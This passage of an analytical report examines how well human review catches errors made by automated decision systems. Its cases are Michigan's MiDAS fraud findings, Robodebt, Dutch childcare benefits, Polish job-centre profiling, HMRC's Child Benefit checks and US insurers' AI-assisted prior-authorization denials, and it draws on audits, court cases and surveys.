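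The audit that the Oversight Board recommended would take much less work than reviewing every removal. If Meta drew 1,000 automated removals at random and experts spent five minutes on each, the review would take about 83 hours. If 4% of the removals were wrong, the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Separate samples of this size for all 24 official EU languages would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, although Meta would need experts in each language. The experts' mistakes would add some uncertainty, but the sample would include removals that users never appealed. An outside body could repeat the check if Meta gave it the same posts.

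## Public benefits: what inquiries, audits and case files found

Michigan has done the kind of audit that the Oversight Board wanted from Meta, one that includes decisions nobody appealed. In 2016 and 2017, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud findings it had made from October 2013 to August 2015, when MiDAS was deciding cases, including more than 60,000 findings that claimants had never challenged. It separated cases the computer had decided alone from those an investigator had handled, so the results can be used to assess what human review added.

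### Michigan's error rates with and without an investigator

Accounts of MiDAS, including one from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), usually give its error rate as 93%. The figure comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the review covered 22,427 cases, and the computer had made the finding in all of them. The final results, which cover the findings that claimants had not appealed, appeared eight months later in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

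| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. Investigators seem to have halved the error rate, but their actual effect could have been much larger or close to zero.

If both groups of cases had the same error rate at the start, 850 of every 1,000 people the computer suspected had not committed fraud. If investigators confirmed all 150 real cases and 44% of the cases they confirmed were wrong, they would have confirmed about 118 wrong ones (118 of 268) and caught 86% of the computer's errors. But if the agency sent investigators the cases with the best evidence, they might have confirmed every one and still been wrong in 44% of them. The published results don't include the cases that investigators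 dropped, which would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

It is also unclear which cases the computer decided alone. The 2017 results attribute 64% of the reviewed findings to the computer, far more than the 14.8% that the agency later estimated in court. If the lower figure is right, staff had at least opened the file in many of the cases in the first row.

Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A finding of intent could add a penalty of four times the overpayment. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that MiDAS had no means of determining intent.

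### Why investigators confirmed wrong findings

Most of the investigators' errors came from a rule they were supposed to follow, which was to average a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among 14,454 cases with staff involvement. The agency had averaged wages this way in 72% of those reversals.

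Employers often reported a single wage total for three months. The agency divided the total by the number of weeks and assumed that the claimant had earned that much every week. A person who was out of work in April and found a job in June would seem to have worked for all three months.

The file of Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued over MiDAS, contains such a calculation. The agency found that she had earned $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and that it had overpaid her by $362 each week. Those identical amounts couldn't show which weeks she had worked. The overpayments came to $4,706 over 13 weeks, and the agency added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement during her bankruptcy, so the averaging doesn't prove that she was innocent.

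An investigator who followed the policy would have reached the same result as the computer, however long she spent on the file. Without the averaging cases, the agency would have reversed about 13% of the findings in this group instead of 47.5%. More time or better training would have helped mainly with errors that didn't involve averaging. In 15% of the reversals, for example, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

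Some reversals of findings based on averaging may themselves be mistakes. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often didn't, so missing information now counted in the claimant's favour.

Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She split each payment in half and reported the halves as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud, even though the two-week totals agreed. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name.

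CSG, a consulting company hired by the state, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, but not to agree with it. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". The approval rule might not have prevented disagreement, since screeners in Allegheny County often disagreed with their tool under a similar rule.

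The court files also show that later statements about human review can be unreliable. A witness for the agency examined Kristen Mendyk's file and concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings against her. But in the system's log, each change from a pending case to a closed one is marked "batch", meaning an automatic step. These changes took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

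### The findings nobody appealed

Michigan's claimants formally had five steps for challenging a decision, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw. They could ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. The judges granted two agency supervisors immunity from the lawsuit, partly because the four claimants in the case had been able to appeal before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the agency's notices were adequate.

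Few claimants appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, and claimants left 62,784 unchallenged, an appeal rate of about 7%. The agency eventually reversed about 44,000 of the unchallenged findings.

These numbers include the outcomes of cases that nobody appealed, so they can be compared with appealed cases, which is impossible for most health insurance denials. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state audit in which only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal. If that rate applied to all 4,955 appeals, 92% of appealed findings were overturned, compared with 70% of the findings that nobody appealed. In that case, a wrong finding was four or five times as likely to be appealed as a correct one. Claimants had some ability to judge which findings to appeal, but about nine in ten wrong findings still went unappealed.

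One reason was that people didn't know about them. The state auditor also found that in 2014 the agency failed to give proper notice to people it accused of fraud. Mendyk's notices went to an old address, and the agency kept collecting money from her while several of its letters came back undeliverable.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan then passed a law that bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved in these cases doubted whether staff were reviewing every flag, and a lawyer at a legal aid centre said automatic findings were continuing. The state promised more than $20.8 million in refunds after its review, and a separate settlement with claimants came to $20 million.

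### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income over a whole year. The woman in the earlier example earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights and truthfully declared nothing while she drew benefits in the other 13. To see how large a false debt this creates, suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. With no income, she was entitled to the full A$600. With an averaged income of A$1,000, the system would allow her only

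600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175.

It would therefore demand A$425 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,525 altogether, from someone who owed nothing.

Averaging could also hide a real debt, although only people with false debts had reason to complain. Suppose a man drew benefits all year and concealed two fortnights of work that paid A$1,300 each. Under the same rules, he received A$1,150 too much. But his A$2,600 averages to A$100 a fortnight over the year, which is below the A$150 limit, so the system would find no debt.

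The method gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially exposed to errors because the Australian academic year and tax year don't coincide. If a student finishes her course in November and starts a full-time job in January, her study and her full-time work fall in the same tax year.

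Government staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but BTW Media points out that the scheme changed the scale of the practice and who had to find the evidence. Recipients now had to produce pay records from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The government kept the formal right to a review but moved the burden of proof to people who might no longer have a payslip or an employer to ask.

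Later versions of the scheme gave staff a larger role. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the government still raised debts from averages alone until November 2019. As in Michigan, adding staff could not correct the error while the agency accepted the average as proof.

Successful appeals did not stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many cases. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the government kept sending debt notices based on the same calculation. Appeals over the Colombian cartoon were similarly limited, as each restored a single post.

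The Robodebt Royal Commission, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. According to the record of its *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

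Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method could become government policy, according to the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Part of the answer is that ministers approved a cabinet proposal that did not disclose the intended use of averaging or any legal obstacle to it, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Outside checks also failed. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's criticism of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office.

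### A human decision that the software skipped

Australian jobseekers must attend appointments and apply for jobs in return for their payments. Under rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework, the government can suspend, reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse. Officials once had to impose these penalties. A 2022 law changed this and required a person to consider the jobseeker's circumstances first, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

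Nobody adapted the computer system to the new law, so it continued to cancel payments automatically. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments in this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* also mentions 45 other people whose payments the system cancelled automatically under another section of the law. The two groups make up the 1,009 recipients in Information Age's *Not lawful*.

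The unlawful cancellations began in April 2022, before the government set up the Robodebt commission that August, although AAP presents the 2022 law as a response to the commission. The department had been running the faulty process for more than a year when the commission published its findings, and it took another year to stop.

The 964 people lost their payments unlawfully because no official had made the decision the law required. It is much harder to say how many of them would have kept their payments if an official had decided. An official might have kept paying a jobseeker who missed appointments because she was in hospital, but might still have cancelled payments to someone with no excuse. If an official had signed each cancellation without asking about such circumstances, the same people would have lost their payments, though the department's records would have looked more compliant.

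InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the law also required a safeguard for automated decisions, which the department never developed. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the head of the employment department accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

### Dutch officials and the unexplained score

Dutch parents pay for daycare and claim part of the cost back from the state. The tax authority used a model to score their applications for the risk of errors, and an official reviewed each one with a high score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no information on why the score was high.

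Such an official could look for mistakes in the application, but she couldn't tell whether the model's score was based on something in the family's accounts or something irrelevant. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" was one of the model's inputs and that non-Dutch parents received higher scores. People on a tax office blacklist also received higher scores, according to another article in the AI Incident Database. They couldn't find out why they were on the list.

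Even a perfect reviewer could not have corrected the unequal selection, because she saw only the families the model selected. Suppose 5% of families make a mistake in their application, whatever their nationality. Officials check 10% of the Dutch families and 40% of the others, and find every mistake in the applications they check. They then demand money from 0.5% of the Dutch families and 2% of the others. Each demand is correct, so an audit of the officials' decisions would find no errors, even though non-Dutch families are four times as likely to receive a demand.

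OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes parents whose supposed debts reached six figures and whose benefits stopped while they were trying to pay. Tens of thousands of parents faced accusations of fraud. When a mistake on a form can have such consequences, an official who only confirms the mistake gives the family little protection.

A Dutch parliamentary commission put most of the blame for the childcare benefit failings on people and institutions. Its 500-page report accused those in power of being "blind to people, blind to justice" and warned that the same thing could happen again (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

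Compensation payments have also involved errors. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which spoke to seven people closely involved and saw internal emails. These sources indicate that the finance ministry paid at least €30,000 each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials. If so, at least €600 million went to the wrong people.

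### Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres divided unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, which determined the help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and the profile depended on the total.

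The interview left little room for individual circumstances. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. The computer put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which offered the least chance of help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third profile.

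Clerks could change the result, but reportedly did so in only about 0.6% of cases. If one result in ten was wrong, they corrected at most about 6% of the errors.

In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, so many clerks must have left results alone despite thinking little of the tool. They may have lacked the time to challenge the results, or feared having to justify a change to a manager. Some may also have altered the outcome without overriding it. A clerk who thought a woman belonged in another profile could choose a different one of the 22 answers, and the statistics would record the result as unchanged.

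Unemployed people could do little about a wrong profile. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied statistics from 100 job centres, asked the government to give the unemployed a right of appeal. The legal challenge that helped to end the system had a different basis. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court because parliament had not specified in law which data the tool could use. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, likewise look for the differences between the law and the algorithm in decisions made "backstage" while the government was developing the tool.

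### A payroll check that worked until HMRC dropped it

The UK's tax authority, HMRC, removed a check that had caught some of a system's errors in time. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, which generally must live in the UK. It may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family has moved abroad.

HMRC matched its claimants against the Home Office's travel records to find such families. These records come mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, and they can include people who never boarded. The UK doesn't record exits at the border. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC knew the records could not prove where anyone lived.

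In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff looked each person up in the payroll system, PAYE. If an employer had been paying them in the UK during or after their supposed absence, staff dropped the case and the benefit continued. Otherwise, HMRC stopped the payments and asked the person to prove where they lived.

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit for the August 2025 rollout, but they weren't available in time. It decided the payroll check was too difficult for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

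| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before payments stop | After payments stop | Before payments stop |
| Time to reply before payments stop | None | None | One month |
| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 | 50 a week at first, then 100 |
| Matches confirmed as ineligible | 54% | 38% | – |

In the pilot, the payroll check caught about a quarter of the wrong matches before anyone lost money. It removed 12% of all matches, but 46% were wrong, meaning that HMRC either dropped the case after looking at the payroll records or found the family eligible. The check couldn't help self-employed people, who don't appear in PAYE. HMRC stopped payments to about 1,400 people in the pilot whom it never found ineligible. It still judged the pilot a success because 61% of the enquiries it opened ended in a finding of ineligibility. That 61%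 may include some eligible families, because people who never replied lost their benefit for good.

In the first rollout, 59% of the matches were wrong by the same measure, affecting about 14,000 people. A payroll check as good as the pilot's would have spared roughly 3,700 of them the suspension. Many of the others might have avoided it if HMRC had written to them before stopping their payments.

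Sources differ on how many families were affected. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives about 13,700. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives over 8,000 eligible claimants, perhaps because it leaves out those whose payments restarted after a payroll check. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gives the highest number, 17,000, or about 71% of all enquiries. That share and the 38% that HMRC found ineligible add up to more than 100%, probably because HMRC restarted some payments before it had finished checking, or to people who had been ineligible only temporarily.

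The lower share of ineligible people in the rollout has several possible causes. HMRC believes it found fewer because it began to accept confirmation by telephone, without documents. If so, some families abroad may have kept their benefit by giving false answers. The rollout also accidentally used travel records from the previous five years instead of twelve months, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. This may help explain cases like Simon Pilbrow's. His family spent five days in Vienna in 2023 and flew back to Heathrow. According to The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, HMRC told him in 2025 that it had no record of his return.

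Proving residence was difficult. People who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Northern Ireland residents who flew out from there and returned through Ireland had no return flight to the UK on record. HMRC took more than 22,500 calls about the rollout in seven months. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63.

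Staff had agreed to move the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official was responsible for approving it. The chair of the Treasury Select Committee, which questions HMRC on behalf of Parliament, called this a "costly error" (BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*). HMRC reacted faster than Michigan or the Australian government. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it brought back a simplified payroll check, restarted some payments automatically and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. It still estimates that the rollout saved £60 million.

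Unlike Michigan's investigators and the Dutch officials, the staff who did the payroll check had a second, independent source, the employer's payments, that could contradict the travel records. They also knew what would justify dropping the case. Australia's compliance officers had worked in a similar way before 2016, collecting payslips before they calculated a debt.

Michigan's review of its old cases supports this explanation, since staff evidently could recognise a wrong finding when the rules let them. The agency re-examined fraud findings it had made or accepted, and reversed about 70% of them once it could no longer rely on averaged wages and staff had begun to contact claimants.

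For its second rollout, HMRC has added quality checks, follow-up calls to claimants and records of ferry and train journeys. It no longer includes people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. It will need enough staff who can read payroll records to take on more cases, which it plans to do as long as the results are good.

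## What insurers, doctors, caseworkers and moderators report

Health insurers say a qualified clinician reviews every denial based on medical need. In a December 2025 survey of American doctors, only 24% agreed that this was happening. Both groups have a stake in the answer, and they were asked few questions about whether reviewers change anything.

### What insurers told state regulators

In October 2024, sixteen US states sent a questionnaire to large health insurers and others with a significant market share, with replies due by 22 January 2025. Ninety-three companies took part. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators, analysed the answers and reported in its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* that 78 of the companies (84%) used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. The questions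 covered individual, employer and student plans, but not Medicare Advantage.

The survey's definition of AI included some traditional statistical models but excluded software that only applies fixed rules. An insurer whose only automated system resembled PxDx could therefore have truthfully answered that it used no AI.

Mello and colleagues cite survey figures of 37% for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management, a broad term for managing how patients use care. All three match NAIC's counts only if they include companies that planned to start within a year.

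| Area | Already in use | Planned within a year | Share in use | Share including plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 19% | 37% |
| Deciding claims | 31 | 10 | 33% | 44% |
| Utilization and quality management | 42 | 10 | 45% | 56% |

Much of the last row has little to do with denials. Of the 54 companies that used, planned or were exploring AI for utilization management in their individual plans, 42 mentioned preventing hospital readmissions and only 14 mentioned concurrent review.

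Even the count of 18 for prior authorization is doubtful. In the questions about individual plans, 29 companies said they already used AI to review requests for approval. Some may have counted this as utilization management in the general question. Insurers' descriptions of how people supervise a tool deserve some caution if their answers differ this much on whether they use it at all.

Far fewer companies reported using AI to look for denials. Of the 76 that sold individual plans, nine used, planned or were exploring AI to "review prior authorizations for denial". According to NAIC's summary, 12% of companies "use" AI for this purpose, but five of the nine were only researching it, which leaves four (5%). *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives lower counts for the other types of plan: seven companies for small employers, five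 for large employers and two for students. These counts also include companies that were only planning or exploring this use of AI.

### What they said about human review

The regulators asked insurers how much human intervention their AI involved and let them answer in their own words. Most answers describe policies. One company requires a person to review the output of any high-risk project before anyone acts on it. Another wrote that AI may inform human decisions but should not replace them. The NAIC later announced that insurers reported human oversight "integrated into AI-driven decision-making". That summarizes the answers fairly, but a policy requiring review does not show how carefully people review the output.

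One insurer said its possible safeguards include "decision timing monitoring tools designed to detect potential automation bias" among people who rely on AI. It did not say whether it uses these tools for denials or what it has found with them. But it evidently considers review times worth measuring, and a regulator could ask to see them.

The regulators also asked what percentage of each company's algorithms fell into each of several categories:

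- automation, in which the system acts without human intervention;
- augmentation, in which it suggests an answer and a person decides;
- support, in which it only provides information;
- other uses.

Of 84 companies, 54 reported no automation, another 27 reported 5% or less, and two reported 75%. Augmentation was much more common, with 57 companies reporting at least some.

Augmentation covers both a doctor who studies a file for twenty minutes and one who confirms fifty denials with a click, because in both cases the system recommends a decision and a person makes it. Counting algorithms also ignores how many cases each one handles. A company with 20 algorithms, one of which runs automatically, reports 5% automation even if that one handles 90% of its cases. One respondent rightly complained that the question was "very poorly worded" and asked whether to count decisions by number or by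 impact.

### The 2025 pledge and the executives

On 23 June 2025, more than 60 insurers promised to reform prior authorization. They committed to having a "licensed and qualified clinician" review all denials based on medical necessity. According to Henry's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*, this commitment took effect immediately, while other parts of the pledge had deadlines in 2026 and 2027.

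Word & Brown's *Doctors Skeptical of Insurers’ Pledges to Rein in Prior Authorization* points out that the insurers did not promise a reviewer in the same specialty as the treating doctor. They also presented clinical review as something they already did. The National Health Law Program, a patient rights group, objected that the commitments "largely repeat existing obligations", according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*.

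The same article quotes a slide in which AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says insurers will use AI only for faster approvals, "not for denials based on medical necessity without a clinician review". The phrase "without a clinician review" leaves room for software to propose a denial, provided that a clinician reviews it.

UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna have said that AI does not deny care, TechTarget reported. Four companies told regulators that they already used AI to review requests for denial, but this doesn't contradict those statements. NAIC keeps the companies' names confidential, so the four may be other insurers. The four may also have meant that software marks a request as a likely denial and a clinician then signs the denial.

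### What doctors believe

Each year the American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of US physicians, surveys 1,000 practising doctors about prior authorization. The latest survey took place online in December 2025 and had 44 questions. Of the doctors surveyed, 60% were specialists and 40% were primary care doctors, and all spent at least 20 hours a week with patients.

The AMA has a stake in the results. It campaigns for limits on prior authorization, and Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* describes its support for a bill that two House committees approved in 2026. Its members also lose time and income when insurers refuse to pay. For the previous year's survey, the AMA drew its sample from a panel run by the medical website Medscape and accepted only doctors who complete prior authorization requests in a typical week. That restriction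 makes sense for questions about paperwork, but it excludes doctors who rarely deal with insurers' reviews.

Six in ten doctors expressed concern that AI leads to more denials, or will. AMA (2026) published the question as "How concerned are you" that insurers' use of AI "increases/will increase" denial rates. This wording covers both present and future effects, so a doctor who has seen no effect but fears one gives the same answer as a doctor who thinks AI is already causing denials. The question also doesn't ask whether AI might reduce denials.

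The year before, the figure was 61%. The association published it under the headline *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* (2025), but the survey measured concern and gave no evidence that AI was causing denials. In AMA's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*, Bruce Scott, then the association's president, also spoke of batch denials with "little or no human review". That matches what former Cigna doctors said about PxDx, but a survey of treating doctors can't establish how common such denials are.

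The 24% figure has a similar weakness. Doctors were asked how much they agreed that denials "are being reviewed by a licensed and qualified clinician". The AMA announced that only 24% "report that such reviews are consistently conducted by appropriately qualified clinicians". But the question did not include the word "consistently", and doctors who did not agree may have been unsure. Most doctors would find it hard to know, since they receive the denial and not the reviewer's file. Mello and colleagues note that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

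Doctors have better evidence when they speak to the reviewer. In a peer-to-peer review, the treating doctor explains to a clinician at the insurer why the patient needs the treatment. Only 16% of doctors who take part in these calls say the insurer's clinician often or always has appropriate qualifications. The AMA defined these as a licence in the doctor's state and the same specialty as a physician who typically handles the condition. This definition is stricter than the insurers' pledge, so a reviewer could meet the pledge without meeting the definition. The calls also follow disputed requests, and a doctor who has just lost an argument may judge the clinician harshly.

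The share was also 16% in December 2024, before the pledge, so doctors noticed no improvement in the first six months. But the insurers had never promised to match specialties.

Doctors' impressions can differ from insurers' statistics without either being false. In the 2025 survey, 32% of doctors said insurers often or always denied their requests, while UnitedHealthcare says it approves around 92%. Doctors and their staff complete an average of 40 requests per doctor each week. If insurers denied 8% of them, the average doctor would receive about three denials a week, which many people would call "often".

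Some doctors may be too quick to give up on appeals because they underestimate their chances. When the 2024 survey asked doctors why they don't appeal, 67% said they didn't expect to win, based on past experience. Yet Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about four in five appealed denials that year. Doctors may have been thinking of other types of insurance, where appeals succeed less often, or of cases too weak to appeal. But if many do underestimate their chances, insurers will hear about fewer of their own mistakes.

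### What people inside the process describe

For *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, Paul interviewed Jude Odu, who once worked in UnitedHealthcare's appeals and denials department. Odu watched the committee that decided cases but was not a member. He recalled that nurses and a medical director would discuss a case "for maybe 30 seconds" before the director said "Denied" and closed the file.

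This was before insurers used AI for such decisions, so reviews can be hurried without it. But Odu saw only the meeting, and a nurse may have spent much longer preparing the file. He also claims that insurers now leave the work "almost 100%" to AI, but he gives no evidence, and the insurers' own answers contradict this. He runs a company that uses AI to find waste in health plans, so he has a commercial interest in how insurers use the technology.

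Many Polish job centres considered their profiling tool useless, yet clerks rarely changed its results. Like the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment, the clerks may have been unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines.

### Why reviewers may agree even when they are free to disagree

The time it takes to disagree can limit how often a reviewer does it. Suppose a content moderator has a shift of T minutes and must finish N posts that software proposes to remove. Confirming a removal takes c minutes. Keeping the post takes o minutes, because she has to write down her reasons. The largest number of removals she can reject is

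(T − Nc) / (o − c).

If a moderator has 480 minutes to review 800 proposed removals, and needs half a minute to confirm a removal and three minutes to reject one, confirming them all would leave her 80 minutes. Each rejection takes an extra 2.5 minutes, so she can reject at most 32. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, she can save only 32 of the 80 wrongly flagged posts, even if she recognises every one. If her manager raises the target to 900 posts, she can save only 12 of 90.

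In this example, everyone could describe the process truthfully and still seem to disagree. The platform could say a person decides every case. The moderator could say nobody has ever forbidden her to keep a post. A user whose harmless post disappeared could say nobody considered it properly. A claims doctor or benefit caseworker with a daily target would face the same limit if disagreeing took longer than agreeing.

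An employer could remove this limit by making both decisions equally quick, but then reviewers would leave no explanation when they overruled the software. It could instead require written reasons for both decisions, but at three minutes a post, the moderator would finish 160 posts in a shift, so the platform would need five times as many moderators. A cheaper compromise would be to stop counting rejected removals towards the target, or to give extra time for each one.

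### What a future survey should ask

Reviewers can honestly misjudge how well they check cases, just as the pilots remembered cues that had never appeared. Asking reviewers whether they consider each case carefully would therefore mostly measure how careful they think they are.

Reviewers would find it harder to answer with a general impression if they were asked about a recent event, for example, "The last time you thought the system's proposal was wrong, did you change it, and if not, why not?" They should be able to answer anonymously, without going through their employer. Their answers would help distinguish people who never notice errors from people who notice them but lack the time or permission to act. Software designers could help the first group by showing them better information, while the second group needs different targets or managers.

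Regulators should ask insurers, "Of the denials your software proposed last quarter, how many did reviewers reverse before they took effect?" The question should cover fixed-rule systems, and regulators should also ask for the median review time. The sixteen states surveyed insurers under their legal powers to examine them, but agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance with the law, which may have made insurers more candid. For override counts, regulators would also need to check a sample against the companies' logs.

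Many insurers may already have their software's error rate, the other number needed to calculate an upper limit on the detection rate. According to Humphreys, 69 of 84 companies said they document how accurate their models' outcomes are.
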